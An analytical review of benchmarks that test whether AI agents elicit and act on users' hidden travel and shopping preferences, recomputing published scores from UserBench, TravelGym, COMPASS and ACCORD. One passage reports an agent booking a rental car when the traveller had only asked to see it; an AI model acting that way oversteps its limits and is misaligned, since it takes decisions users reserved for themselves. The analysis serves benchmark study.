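GPT-4o more than doubled its score even though the user revealed only about half as many preferences to it as before. Qian and colleagues attribute gains of this kind to guessing and to covering as many options as possible, and a rough calculation supports this explanation. For a trip with three parts, an agent could spend three turns on searches and fifteen on answers, submitting five of the 13 realistic options for each part without speaking to the user. If it picked these at random, the five would include a correct option about 80% of the time and the best one 38% of the time, for an average score of about 0.7.

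GPT-4o still found the best option for 65% of the parts, far more than 38%, so it was not guessing blindly. It may have started with the cheapest options because the user had mentioned the budget, or made good use of the few hints it received.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet learnt more about the user in this version than in the first. Claude's active elicitation rate was just over 30%, so extra answers did not always replace questions. Qwen3-8B, one of the smallest models, barely improved, going from 0.180 to 0.182.

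A high score with several choices can indicate good service, depending on the setting. A travel website that shows five hotels leaves the decision to the customer, who can recognise a good one without having described it beforehand. An agent that books on the customer's behalf gets one attempt, so the single-choice score is a better guide to how it would perform.

### Later scores

In September 2025, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, turned UserBench into TravelGym, one of eight environments for training and testing agents. TravelGym keeps UserBench's data and its scoring of the final choice, but puts them behind a tool interface that all eight environments share and limits the agent to 16 turns. Six months later, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, published TravelGym scores for another set of models. Only GPT-4o mini appears in all three papers:

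| Agent | UserBench, one choice (July 2025) | TravelGym (September 2025) | TravelGym (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.329 | 0.364 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.317 | 0.347 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.255 | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.166 | 0.098 | 0.596 |
| GPT-4.1 | not tested | not tested | 0.554 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not tested | not tested | 0.574 |

Qian and colleagues write that models, even the top commercial ones, did substantially worse in TravelGym than in the original benchmark. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, this is true only when TravelGym is compared with the version that allowed several choices. Compared with their single-choice scores, both scored slightly higher in TravelGym and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored twice as high, while GPT-4o mini and the untrained Qwen3 14B and 32B models did worse.

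The much higher scores from 2026, including Gemini 3 Flash's 0.574, do not show that newer agents understand users better than GPT-4o did. The test must have become easier, at least for GPT-4o mini. In March 2026, that model scored six times as high as it had in September 2025 and outscored GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. In UserBench, it reached only 0.283 even with several choices.

GPT-4o played the user in the September tests and GPT-4o mini in the later ones, but this difference alone is unlikely to explain the jump. When Kong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 play the user for an agent they had trained, the agent's average score across all the environments rose only from 0.552 to 0.558. The score in TravelGym could have changed more than the average, and one trained agent may not be typical. Still, a sixfold difference probably has other causes too, such as the instructions given to the agent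 or the way the program reads its answers.

Later papers have not settled the matter. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EAU*, took their scores for commercial models from Kong and colleagues instead of rerunning the tests. A four-billion-parameter model that they trained scored 0.615 under similar conditions, ahead of all three commercial models. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) uses 50 TravelGym tasks with four types of user each, and measures success by a reward of up to 2.4 that includes another model's judgement of the itinerary. TravelGym scores from different papers can therefore mean quite different things, so agents are best compared only within one paper.

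Nobody appears to have published agent scores on UserBench or TravelGym for the leading commercial models of 2026. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) does assess three of those models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but on how realistically they play users.

The nearest evidence about newer agents comes from *Trip+* (2026), a separate benchmark of trip planning over several rounds of conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first for producing feasible plans and for meeting hard constraints, but scores for soft preferences were lower. This result is closer to the common claim about agents than anything in UserBench, because *Trip+* scores hard constraints and soft preferences separately. UserBench's figures come from models that are now more than a year old, and they may well underestimate current agents.

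## Where agents lose the preferred option in UserBench

When agents in UserBench miss the option the user prefers, they usually haven't found a correct one either. Qian and colleagues report averages of 22% correct and 15% best, which means that agents found no correct option in about nine out of ten cases where they missed the best one.

When agents chose a correct option, they picked the best one about two-thirds of the time. The calculated rate was 82% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% for GPT-4o and 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest of the eleven models. All eleven beat the one-in-three rate expected from choosing randomly among the three correct options. This last step mostly involves adding up prices. The travel tasks in *ACCORD*, which reuse UserBench's trips, remove it by leaving only one option per booking that satisfies every preference.

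### What an agent could achieve by guessing

A random pick from all 18 options is correct 17% of the time, against 23% for a guesser who rules out the noise options. If the option counts are instead read as four correct options out of 19, these figures would be 21% and 29%. For *PersonaChatBench*, a benchmark that gives the same task to several kinds of simulated user, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) reused the 67 test trips that have two parts and four preferences about each. They counted 18 options in each of the 134 lists, which settles the question for those trips.

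The average agent, at 22%, therefore did no better than a guesser who ignores noise. The test contains 1,175 parts (the sum of the published counts for flights, hotels and so on), so an agent's rate is accurate to within about 2.4 percentage points. Qwen3-8B, at 19%, and Llama 3.1 8B, at 17%, were clearly below 23%.

These two agents probably left some parts unanswered. The program ends the episode if an agent replies without calling a tool, and an agent whose searches fail may have no list to choose from. If an agent answered only three-quarters of the parts, an overall rate of 22% would mean about 30% of its answers were correct. Qian and colleagues do not report how many parts went unanswered.

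They also did not test an agent that searches and answers without asking anything, which would show how often prices and common sense are enough to find the preferred option. Deng and colleagues' results give a rough idea. They tested newer agents with a traveller who talks freely, and in 50 of 1,273 opening replies the agent committed to an option before hearing any preferences. It chose correctly in 32 of those 50 cases (64%). This is probably too high for a general baseline, because the agents decided when to commit and may have done so where the answer looked obvious. GPT-5.5, which committed early most often, was correct in 8 of 19 cases. On one trip from New York to Los Angeles, it booked a $280 Southwest flight as the cheapest plausible option, then learnt that the traveller wanted American Airlines and lounge access.

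Even GPT-5.5's 42% is well above 23%. If agents can score this high without asking, the 2025 results look worse than the comparison with random guessing suggests.

### Changing the difficulty

Qian and colleagues varied the test in several ways to find out what makes it hard. Scores fell when they gave the user more preferences about each part without changing the number of parts, and rose when they spread the same total number of preferences over more parts.

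This pattern is evidence against blind guessing. A guesser would score the same whether the user has two preferences or four, because the list of options is equally long. Qian and colleagues suggest that several preferences about one part overload the agent's reasoning, but there is a simpler explanation for some of the drop. An agent that has learnt one preference knows a smaller share of what the user wants when there are four than when there are two, even if it reasons just as well. Suppose that each of the ten wrong options violates exactly one preference. An agent that has learnt one preference out of two can rule out five wrong options. Three of the remaining eight are correct, so a random pick succeeds 38% of the time. An agent that has learnt one out of four can rule out only two or three, and a random pick succeeds 29% of the time.

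Allowing more turns did not reliably raise scores and sometimes lowered them. Qian and colleagues found that longer conversations often became repetitive or drifted off topic. Many agents also stop making progress long before the turn limit. *UserRL* reports that GPT-4o earned its last reward after 3.4 turns on average, out of a possible 16, across its eight environments.

Qian and colleagues ran the same trips several times and found that the best score among the runs rose with the number of runs, while the average stayed flat or fell slightly. They conclude that agents depend on luck, but these results are hard to interpret because the best of several attempts improves for any agent whose answers vary, and the average should stay roughly flat however skilled the agent is.

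UserBench also compares how early agents give their first correct answer. The average turn was 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.9 for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.8 for GPT-4o and 5.0 for Claude 4 Sonnet. The paper takes this as a sign that weaker models guess early. But an agent normally has to search before it can answer, so an average below one is hard to explain unless trips without any correct answer count as zero. Agents that are often wrong would then appear to answer early. The figures fit this explanation, since dividing each model's average by its rate of correct choices gives between 11 and 16 for all eleven models, even though the averages differ more than fivefold.

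### Removing wrong options

The most informative variation shortened the lists. Qian and colleagues removed five options in three different ways and retested four agents on two-part trips. The first two rows below are calculated, and show what random guessing would score:

| Agent | Full list | No noise | Half the wrong options | Two fewer wrong, three fewer noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick from the whole list | 0.144 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
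| Random pick, ignoring noise | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.325 | 0.236 |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 0.344 | 0.360 | 0.350 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.223 | 0.271 | 0.249 | 0.241 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.210 | 0.220 | 0.241 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.214 | 0.225 | 0.199 | 0.203 |

Removing half the wrong options should raise a random guesser's score by about 38%, or by more than 60% if the guesser ignores the noise options. GPT-4o's score rose by 6%, and Qwen3-14B's fell.

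Qian and colleagues conclude that many models gain little from a shorter list because they rely on "shallow guessing". This seems backwards, because removing wrong options helps guessers the most. The small gains suggest that the agents were not picking at random.

Suppose GPT-4o had answered for every part and failed only by choosing wrong options. Removing half of the wrong options at random would remove its mistaken choice about half the time. It would then choose again from eight realistic options, three of them correct. Even if it chose at random, its score should have risen to about 0.44, but it scored 0.36.

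The shortfall may have arisen because many of GPT-4o's failures were missing answers, which a shorter list does not fix. It may also have arisen because several of the wrong options are tempting. If an agent always takes the cheapest realistic hotel, and four wrong hotels are cheaper than any correct one, removing half of the wrong hotels will usually leave another cheap one. Choosing by price alone would still be a shallow strategy, so Qian and colleagues may be right that agents don't engage with the user's preferences, even if "guessing" is the wrong word. The published scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a count of unanswered parts would help.

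### Not asking, misreading and not using

An agent can miss a hidden preference because it never asks about it, misreads the user's hint, or understands the hint but fails to apply it when choosing. UserBench measures how many preferences the user reveals, but not how the agent interprets them.

A rough calculation shows what the revealed preferences were worth. Suppose again that each wrong option violates one preference, with the violations spread evenly. An agent that has received a share *s* of the preferences discards the noise and every wrong option it can rule out, then picks at random from the rest. Its chance of being correct is:

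3 / (3 + 10 × (1 − s))

This is a cautious estimate, because some wrong options violate several preferences and are easier to rule out.

| Agent | Preferences revealed | Expected correct (calculated) | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 29% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34% | 31% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32% | 31% | 22% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 30% | 20% |
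| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 30% | 19% |

All six agents received about the same small share of preferences. By this estimate, even an agent that used those preferences perfectly would be correct only about 30% of the time, so low elicitation limits every agent, including the strongest.

The differences between the agents mostly arise after they receive the preferences. DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models scored about ten points lower than the preferences they received should have allowed. They may have misread the hints, ignored them or left parts unanswered. Some hints may also have come too late. The user volunteered more than half of the preferences that Qwen3-8B received, possibly after it had already chosen.

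Claude 4 Sonnet learnt the most about its users and chose the best option more often than any other agent, but it came third on the overall score. GPT-4o overtook it by choosing more correct options that were not the cheapest, which earn 0.8. If they earned 0.5 instead, Claude would come first by a narrow margin. Claude's third place therefore depends on how much the designers chose to penalise a higher price. This makes it weak evidence for the gap that Qian and colleagues see between understanding preferences and acting on them.

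In some conversations, agents misread the user's hints. *CLEAT* (2026), a paper on training agents to ask useful questions, describes a user in the later version of the travel test who wanted "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained agent copied this phrase into a malformed search, while the trained one found an itinerary that satisfied the preference. The user had revealed the preference to both agents, so counting revealed preferences would not have distinguished them.

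The hints can also mislead agents. Deng and colleagues found that some of UserBench's descriptions mention details that no listing includes. On one trip, the scoring program checked only how many seats the rental car had, but the description also mentioned a large trunk. The traveller brought up the trunk in 113 of 114 conversations, and only 36 of those ended with a booked car. An agent that treated the trunk as a requirement could not confirm that any car was suitable.

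Training methods also have difficulty distinguishing these failures. Kong and colleagues point out that standard methods give no reward to an agent that elicits the right information but then fails to carry out the task, so it receives the same signal as an agent that never asked.

### Whether the simulated user is too strict

An agent can ask often and still elicit few preferences. On a trip with eight preferences, GPT-4o's questions would draw out about two. Only 28% of its messages drew out a preference, so it must have sent about seven. The same arithmetic gives about nine messages for Claude 4 Sonnet and three for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o and Claude evidently talked to the user a fair amount, but most of their messages revealed no preferences.

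The simulator's rules contribute to the problem. Under them, the simulated user rejects a general question about car preferences but accepts "What exact model of the car do you like?" Most people could answer the first question but would struggle with the second. In the San Francisco episode, the user rejected a question that had suggested neighbourhoods, amenities, car types, cuisines and dietary restrictions as possible topics. The agent's next message asked about a dozen specific things, and the user answered only one, whereas a real traveller would probably have answered several.

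Qian and colleagues concede in *UserRL* that such rules make the conversation less natural, but argue that they are needed to compare models fairly. Although a fixed rule is the same for every agent, it favours those whose style of asking happens to fit it.

However, the agents' instructions told them to ask clear, specific questions and avoid general ones, and a rejected question used up only one turn. Both Qwen3-32B and Claude recovered quickly in the published episodes. On a two-part trip, GPT-4o's seven messages, together with its searches and answers, would take up only about 11 or 12 of its 20 turns. It could have kept asking, so the user's strictness only partly explains why agents elicited so few preferences.

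Deng and colleagues reran the test with relaxed rules. Their traveller, played by GPT-6 Luna, reveals preferences in ordinary conversation, and every search returns the full list. After the opening reply, only 2% of the choices that agents recorded were wrong. The 19 agents in the main comparison earned between 84% and 96% of the available credit for the choices they recorded, and even the weaker ones mostly scored above 90%. These agents are more than a year newer than those in the original test, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the friendlier traveller alone.

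About 3% of all recorded choices, including those made in opening replies, were wrong. The average credit was about 93%, so roughly 77% of choices must have been the best option and 20% correct but not the best. Choosing a correct option that wasn't the best was by far the most common error among the choices agents actually made, although it concerned price more than any hidden preference.

Most of the lost marks came from choices that agents never recorded. Agents recorded a choice for 79% of the parts of the trip when the traveller had no special instructions about how to behave, and for 65% when travellers wanted more comparisons, explanations or control. In at least 74% of the parts left open, the agent had mentioned the best option. Many agents had therefore found the preferred option but not completed the task, contrary to the usual summary.

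The traveller may even want a choice left unrecorded. On a trip to Florence, GPT-6 Luna found the same hotel and flight that had earned it full marks with another traveller. This traveller asked to keep both provisional because the listings could not confirm some details, and the agent scored 0. On a trip to Sydney, Gemini 3.7 Flash booked the best rental car when the traveller had only asked to see it. It received full marks for the task, but a separate judge gave it no credit for respecting the traveller's wish to decide. Kimi K3 found the same flight and car, asked whether to book them, and satisfied both measures.

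## Tests in which the preference is stated

In UserBench, agents usually chose while most of the user's preferences were still undisclosed, so their scores don't show how well they would have done if the user had stated those preferences. COMPASS, which Apple and researchers from four universities released in October 2025, comes close to testing this. Its simulated traveller reveals some requirements gradually but also says outright what would make one trip better than another. Agents still often recommended trips that met the requirements but were well short of the best available.

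### Requirements and objectives

Each of the 281 tasks involves a trip to one of 20 US national parks in August 2025. Most tasks have seven or eight hard constraints, such as the budget and the number of guests. In 154 tasks, the soft preference concerns a single number, usually the price but sometimes the review score or the distance to the park. In the other 127, the soft preference is a wish list.

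One business traveller, for example, needs five nights near Grand Teton for no more than $5,500. The traveller would also like a gym, a spa, a restaurant, an airport shuttle, a fridge in the room, at least four stars, a review score of at least 8.5, and a location within 20 km of the park. None of the 103 feasible packages has all eight features. The best, at the Lodge at Jackson Hole, has six and costs $3,256. It is the right answer here, although UserBench would grade an option that missed two preferences as wrong.

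The tasks come in three levels. The first has 142 tasks and involves only a hotel. The second has 69 tasks and adds a flight, and the third has 70 and also adds a permit for a hike or guided tour. Permits make planning harder because they may be available only on certain days, which then determine the dates of the flight and hotel. The hotels, flights and prices come from real booking data, while the permits are invented but modelled on real ones.

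### What the traveller reveals

GPT-5 plays the traveller. The opening message contains some of the hard constraints, and on each later turn the traveller has a 40% to 100% chance of mentioning another, depending on how forthcoming the traveller is. For instance, a solo hiker going to Death Valley opens by asking for the cheapest six-night stay under $1,400, and later mentions needing air conditioning and a hotel within 40 km of the park.

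The hiker states their soft preference, the lowest price, in the first message. Wish lists can come later, but GPT-5 is instructed to state the objective if it has not yet done so. The agent does not have to ask the right question or interpret a hint.

After each recommendation, a program checks the trip against the hard constraints and reports any violations to GPT-5. Half of the simulated travellers reliably point these out, and the other half often overlook them. GPT-5 is also instructed never to comment on how well a trip meets the soft preference. If an agent offered the hiker a suitable room for $1,300, the hiker would probably say it looked good, even though the cheapest suitable stay costs $1,063. A real traveller on a budget might ask whether there was anything cheaper.

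### Scoring against every feasible trip

A program finds the right answers by listing every combination of hotel, flight and permit, discarding those that break a hard constraint, and scoring the rest on the soft preference. The Death Valley task has 51 feasible packages, while a trip to Arches National Park with a flight and a guided tour has 19,589. Qin and colleagues dropped tasks with very few feasible packages and those in which a fifth or more of the feasible packages tied for best.

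They report two measures:

- The *acceptable rate* is the share of tasks in which the agent recommends at least one feasible trip.
- The *optimality rate* is the share of tasks in which its best recommendation is in the top 5%, 10% or 20% of all feasible trips. The main results use 10%.

Suppose that a traveller with a budget of $1,300 wants the cheapest trip, and that ten trips are feasible, costing $900, $940, $980 and so on up to $1,260. The top 10% then contains only the $900 trip, and the top 20% also includes the one for $940. An agent that attempted this task four times might do as follows:

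| Trip recommended | Acceptable | In the top 10% | In the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $940 | Yes | No | Yes |
| $1,180 | Yes | No | No |
| $1,340 | No | No | No |

Its acceptable rate is 75%. Its optimality rate is 25% with a top-10% cut-off, a gap of 50 percentage points, and 50% with a top-20% cut-off, a gap of 25 points.

The optimality rate depends on a trip's rank, not on how much worse it is than the best one. The $940 trip costs only $40 more than the cheapest, but it fails the 10% cut-off, as does the $1,180 trip. When a task has many feasible trips, the measure can instead be lenient. The top 10% for the Arches trip includes almost 2,000 packages, so an agent can count as successful without finding the preferred one.

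### The gap between acceptable and near-optimal trips

Qin and colleagues found a gap of about 20 points between the acceptable rate and the optimality rate for the top 10%. Across the models, the gap ranged from 10.7 to 28.9 points and averaged about 21.7. Both rates are totals that weight the three levels equally, so trips with flights make up two-thirds of each total but only half of the tasks.

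They also ran the whole benchmark five times with Claude 4 Sonnet. Its acceptable rate averaged 67.9%, and its optimality rates varied little between runs. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the averages:

| Cut-off | Optimality rate | Gap to the acceptable rate | Share of acceptable recommendations that made the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 33.7% | 34.2 points | 50% |
| Top 10% | 40.5% | 27.5 points | 60% |
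| Top 20% | 52.6% | 15.3 points | 77% |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the cut-off, so "about 20 points" applies only to the 10% standard. The last column is more informative. If Claude had picked at random from the feasible trips, roughly 10% of its acceptable recommendations would have been in the top 10% (slightly more where several trips tie). The actual figure was 60%, so Claude was clearly taking the traveller's objective into account.

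Qin and colleagues describe agents as reliably meeting constraints but failing to optimise preferences. Claude 4 Sonnet met constraints less reliably than this suggests. It recommended no acceptable trip in 32% of tasks, and an acceptable trip outside the top 10% in 27%. It therefore missed requirements slightly more often than it missed only preferences, even in the benchmark that best fits the common view that agents give correct answers but not the ones users prefer.

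The mix of failures also differs between models. On trips with flights, the open-source Qwen3 models often found no feasible trip. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 still met the constraints on most trips with a hotel and a flight, but more of their recommendations ranked low. An agent can have a small gap because it rarely finds an acceptable trip, and so has few chances to recommend an acceptable but mediocre one.

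### Whether the simulated traveller causes the gap

Agents might do better if the traveller pushed back. One in five of the simulated travellers does so to some extent, by asking the agent to double-check its recommendation. Qin and colleagues compared how often agents reached the top 5% with these travellers and with those who simply accepted:

| Agent | Accepting travellers | Questioning travellers |
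|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.6% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.8% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.5% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.1% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.3% | 14.6% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but with so few questioning travellers, the comparison could easily have missed a ten-point effect. A request to double-check also gives the agent less information than "can you find anything cheaper?", which travellers in COMPASS are not allowed to ask after seeing a trip.

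Agents did worse when the traveller took more turns to reveal all the hard constraints. A constraint revealed late can rule out a trip the agent has already found and force it to search again. But travellers with more constraints also tend to take more turns to reveal them, and their tasks are harder anyway, so the delay may not explain the whole drop.

The traveller's conversation style seems to matter less than Qin and colleagues suggest. They gave the travellers nine styles, including apologetic, long-winded and abusive, and measured how much each agent's top-5% rate varied between them. The standard deviation was 13% of the average for GPT-5 and 43% for Qwen3-8B, which they interpret as GPT-5 being more consistent. But each style covers only about 31 tasks. With groups that small, chance alone would produce figures of about 16% and 43%, so these results are no evidence that style affects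 either agent.

The simulated traveller also makes mistakes. Independent annotators checked 198 of its replies, taken from 45 conversations, against the instructions GPT-5 had received. The traveller invented a requirement or preference in 6.1% of the replies, failed to reveal a requirement as instructed in 4.0%, and wrongly complained about a recommendation in 0.5%. The median score was 4 out of 5 both for clarity and for how naturally the replies fitted the conversation.

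These error rates are low per reply but could matter more per conversation. The 6.1% is 12 replies, which would affect 12 of the 45 conversations if no conversation contained two. An invented wish could also produce the kind of gap that COMPASS measures. If a traveller who is supposed to want the cheapest hotel also asks for a gym, a good agent will find the cheapest hotel with a gym. That hotel meets all the official requirements but may not be among the cheapest 10%, so the agent could lose marks for doing what the traveller asked.

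Such errors probably don't explain most of the gap, since agents facing the same kind of traveller differ widely in how often they reach the top 5%. The optimality rate for conversations without invented wishes would still be useful.

The annotators had no separate error category for a traveller who failed to state the soft preference. The clarity score, which was based on whether the traveller had explained what would make one hotel better than another, covers this only partly. The evidence that agents knew the objective is therefore strongest for tasks like the hiker's, where it is in the opening message, and weaker for wish lists of eight or ten features, because GPT-5 might leave one out.

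The check shows that GPT-5 mostly followed its script as the simulated user. Although it is described as a test of realism, the annotators did not compare GPT-5 with people planning their own trips. GPT-5 was also the strongest agent in the comparison above, and the check cannot show whether it benefited from talking to another copy of itself.

### Too little searching

A traveller who asks for the cheapest trip has told the agent how to rank the options, but the agent still has to find them. Each hotel search covers particular dates, and each flight search covers a particular route and pair of dates. If the traveller's dates are flexible, the first search that finds a suitable trip may cover only a small part of what is available. An agent that stops there has no good reason to think the trip is the cheapest.

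Qin and colleagues illustrate this with a request they wrote themselves, in which one person wanted the cheapest five-day trip from New York's JFK airport to Yellowstone, at any time in August, for at most $2,200. They also asked the agents to explain their searches. GPT-5 looked up which days of the week the dates fell on, concentrated on Tuesday to Friday departures because it expected lower prices then, and sampled flights from early, middle and late August. Midweek trips in the database are in fact cheaper on average.

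Claude 4 Sonnet tried only two departure dates, 5 and 12 August, and didn't explain why. A five-day trip within August can start on any of 27 days, so it had no prices for the other 25. Both dates were Tuesdays, so it may have chosen them on the same assumption about midweek prices as GPT-5, or it may have been lucky. It also booked hotel dates that didn't match the flights, so its trip was not even acceptable. The example is clearer evidence of a thin search than of an agent settling for an acceptable trip, and a single request can't establish how often either happens.

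The results across the whole benchmark are better evidence. Qin and colleagues sorted the tasks by search complexity and counted only recommended trips that met the hard constraints. GPT-5 reached the top 5% in more than 80% of the easy tasks but only about 60% of the hard ones. Since all the counted trips were feasible, the drop must come from how well GPT-5 searched for and compared trips. Its high rate on easy tasks also suggests that it understood the objective.

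Qin and colleagues' revised version of the paper, retitled *Benchmarking Constrained Optimization in LLM Agents*, measures search more directly by counting the distinct, working tool calls an agent makes and the distinct hotel, flight and permit offers those calls return. Stronger agents such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 made more calls and retrieved more offers than weaker ones such as Qwen3-8B.

More searching did not always help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely made more than 30 distinct calls, and when it did, it reached the top 5% less often. A version of the same model that could write code often passed 30 calls and still did well, which suggests that the drop was not simply due to hard tasks requiring more searches. Qin and colleagues conclude that some agents see too few options and others cannot process all the options they see. Code presumably helps with the second problem because a short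 program can add up and sort hundreds of combined prices, which is laborious and error-prone in prose.

Fewer than 1% of the leading models' tool calls were faulty, so these models rarely failed because they couldn't use the search tool. The error rate reached 12% for Qwen3-8B, mostly because it entered invalid parameters. But a call can run without error and still be a poor choice, as when an agent searches the wrong week.

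*ConstraintBench* (2026) removes the need to search by giving the model all the information at the start. Its 200 problems come from ten areas of operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources. Models struggled mainly to find a solution that met every constraint, and had less trouble optimising among valid solutions. The tasks are too different from booking a holiday for a direct comparison, but the result fits the view that much of the gap in COMPASS comes from having to look for the options.

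Asking the user more questions would do little to close this part of the gap. The Yellowstone traveller had already told Claude that price was what mattered and that any date in August would do, so Claude needed to look at more dates to find the cheapest trip.

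## Tests that vary how a preference can be discovered

Unlike the Yellowstone traveller, who knew what mattered and said so, some users want something that isn't available or don't know they care about a feature until someone mentions it. *ACCORD*, released in August 2026, sorts hidden preferences by how an agent can discover them and scores each kind separately. It has 100 shopping tasks in a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products, and 100 travel tasks adapted from UserBench.

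### Four kinds of preference

In one of the shopping tasks, a shopper with lactose intolerance and gluten sensitivity has switched to a plant-based diet and wants a protein powder for no more than $45. In one of the travel tasks, a traveller needs a flight from New York to San Francisco on 15 December and a hotel there for five nights. Between them, these two users have preferences of every kind:

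| Kind | Protein powder | Trip | What the simulated user reveals, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed when asked | Dairy-free, gluten-free | Direct flight, washer and dryer at the hotel | The preference, if the agent asks about it directly |
| Flexible | Non-GMO | King-size room | That they could do without it, once the agent reports difficulty |
| Unattainable | Strawberry flavour, or else vanilla | Business-class upgrade under $150, or else under $200 | The fallback, once the agent reports that the first choice is unavailable |
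| Triggered | A pack of 19 servings | No flights with United, Alaska or American | The preference, once the agent mentions that exact detail |

An agent that misses a preference earns partial credit only if the preference is flexible. The shopper would be 40% satisfied with a powder that isn't non-GMO, so an agent that picks one scores 0.4 on that preference. An agent that picks a room without a king-size bed scores 0.7 on the bed preference. The simulated user never discloses these numbers.

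When a preference is unattainable, the agent earns full credit for meeting the fallback. For example, if the agent asks about flavour, the shopper says strawberry. The agent then has to search, notice that no suitable strawberry powder exists and tell the shopper, who settles for vanilla. In principle, an agent that bought vanilla without asking would get the same credit. The travel tasks make such luck less likely by including a decoy for each unattainable preference, an option that satisfies everything else but fails the fallback.

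Triggered preferences are meant to capture wishes that people form while shopping. *ACCORD* gives the example of a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates until the agent mentions a shoe that has them. The two examples in the table are less convincing. Few shoppers discover while shopping that they want exactly 19 servings, and a traveller who avoids three airlines presumably knew this beforehand. A real traveller would answer "Are there any airlines you'd rather not fly with?", but the simulated one is instructed to deflect such general questions until the agent names the detail.

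Shopping tasks average about five preferences and travel tasks about eleven. Just under half of the travel preferences are ones the simulated user reveals when asked, and flexible and unattainable preferences make up about a fifth each. Triggered preferences make up 16% of the total in travel but only 7% in shopping.

### Keeping the simulated user to its instructions

GPT-5.1 plays the user. It writes a brief private rationale and then a reply of one or two sentences. Before the agent sees the reply, a second call to a language model checks it against the user's instructions and the conversation so far. The check looks for errors such as accepting an option that violates a firm preference or revealing a triggered preference too early. If it finds one, GPT-5.1 rewrites the reply, up to five times.

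The designers also applied eight tests to replies from actual conversations, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. GPT-5.1, as the simulated user, passed every applicable test in 94% of its shopping replies and 83% of its travel replies. It was good at keeping triggered preferences hidden but less good at revealing them. When the agent mentioned the exact detail that should trigger a preference, GPT-5.1 revealed it only 78% of the time in shopping and 75% in travel. It also disclosed some fallbacks too early, failing that test 16% of the time in shopping and 13% in travel.

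An agent that does the right thing may therefore still not learn of a triggered preference, which lowers scores for this kind of preference. Early disclosure makes unattainable preferences somewhat easier to satisfy.

### Completed tasks and satisfied preferences

*ACCORD* tested five agents with ReAct, a standard prompt that has the agent write a short rationale before each action, and with a prompt about uncertainty that brought no consistent gain. These are the ReAct results. The average score covers completed tasks only:

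| Agent | Shopping: completed | Average score | Perfect | Travel: completed | Average score | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 0.76 | 25.7% | 100% | 0.81 | 21% |
| GPT-5.1 | 95% | 0.70 | 25% | 98% | 0.66 | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93% | 0.69 | 20% | 100% | 0.80 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.3% | 0.68 | 15.7% | 91% | 0.69 | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72% | 0.64 | 17% | 95.7% | 0.61 | 4.3% |

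Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed every trip but satisfied every preference in about a fifth of them. GPT-5.1 completed almost as many but satisfied every preference in only 6%, even though GPT-5.1 also played the traveller. In both domains, completion rates are a poor indicator of how well the result suited the user.

*ACCORD* specifies one run of each task per agent in its description of the experiments, but three in the caption of its main results. Most of the rates are whole percentages, as a single run through 100 tasks would produce, but a few are not, so the number of runs may have varied between agents. With one run, chance could easily move Claude's 21% by four points in either direction. Claude's lead over GPT-5.1 in travel is too large to be luck, but its lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 might not be.

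### Why a high average goes with few perfect trips

A perfect trip requires the agent to satisfy about eleven preferences at once. If Claude satisfied each one with a probability of 0.81, independently of the others, it would satisfy all of them in 0.81^11.25, or about 9%, of trips. The same calculation for the other agents, allowing for trips they didn't complete, gives:

| Agent | Average score in travel | Perfect trips expected (calculated) | Perfect trips observed |
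|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.80 | 8% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.69 | 1% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.66 | 1% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | Under 1% | 4.3% |

Every agent handled trips perfectly more often than it would have if its successes were independent, so they must cluster in certain trips. The task design makes this more likely because an agent that finds the one right option among the 14 or so for a booking satisfies all the preferences about that booking at once, including any it never heard about.

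Trips also differ in how many preferences they have, which accounts for some of the clustering. If half the trips had six preferences and half had sixteen, the average would still be about eleven, but the expected share of perfect trips at 0.81 would rise from 9% to 16%, because trips with fewer preferences are much easier to get completely right.

A shopping task has fewer preferences and only one purchase, and the calculation there gives Claude a perfect outcome rate of 25%, almost exactly the observed rate. The rate is low simply because Claude satisfies each preference about three-quarters of the time and has to satisfy several at once.

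### Scores by kind of preference

Each cell in this table gives the shopping score first and the travel score second:

| Agent | Revealed when asked | Flexible | Unattainable | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.61 | 0.23 / 0.65 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.79 / 0.68 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.71 / 0.49 | 0.18 / 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 / 0.87 | 0.87 / 0.95 | 0.67 / 0.58 | 0.15 / 0.66 |
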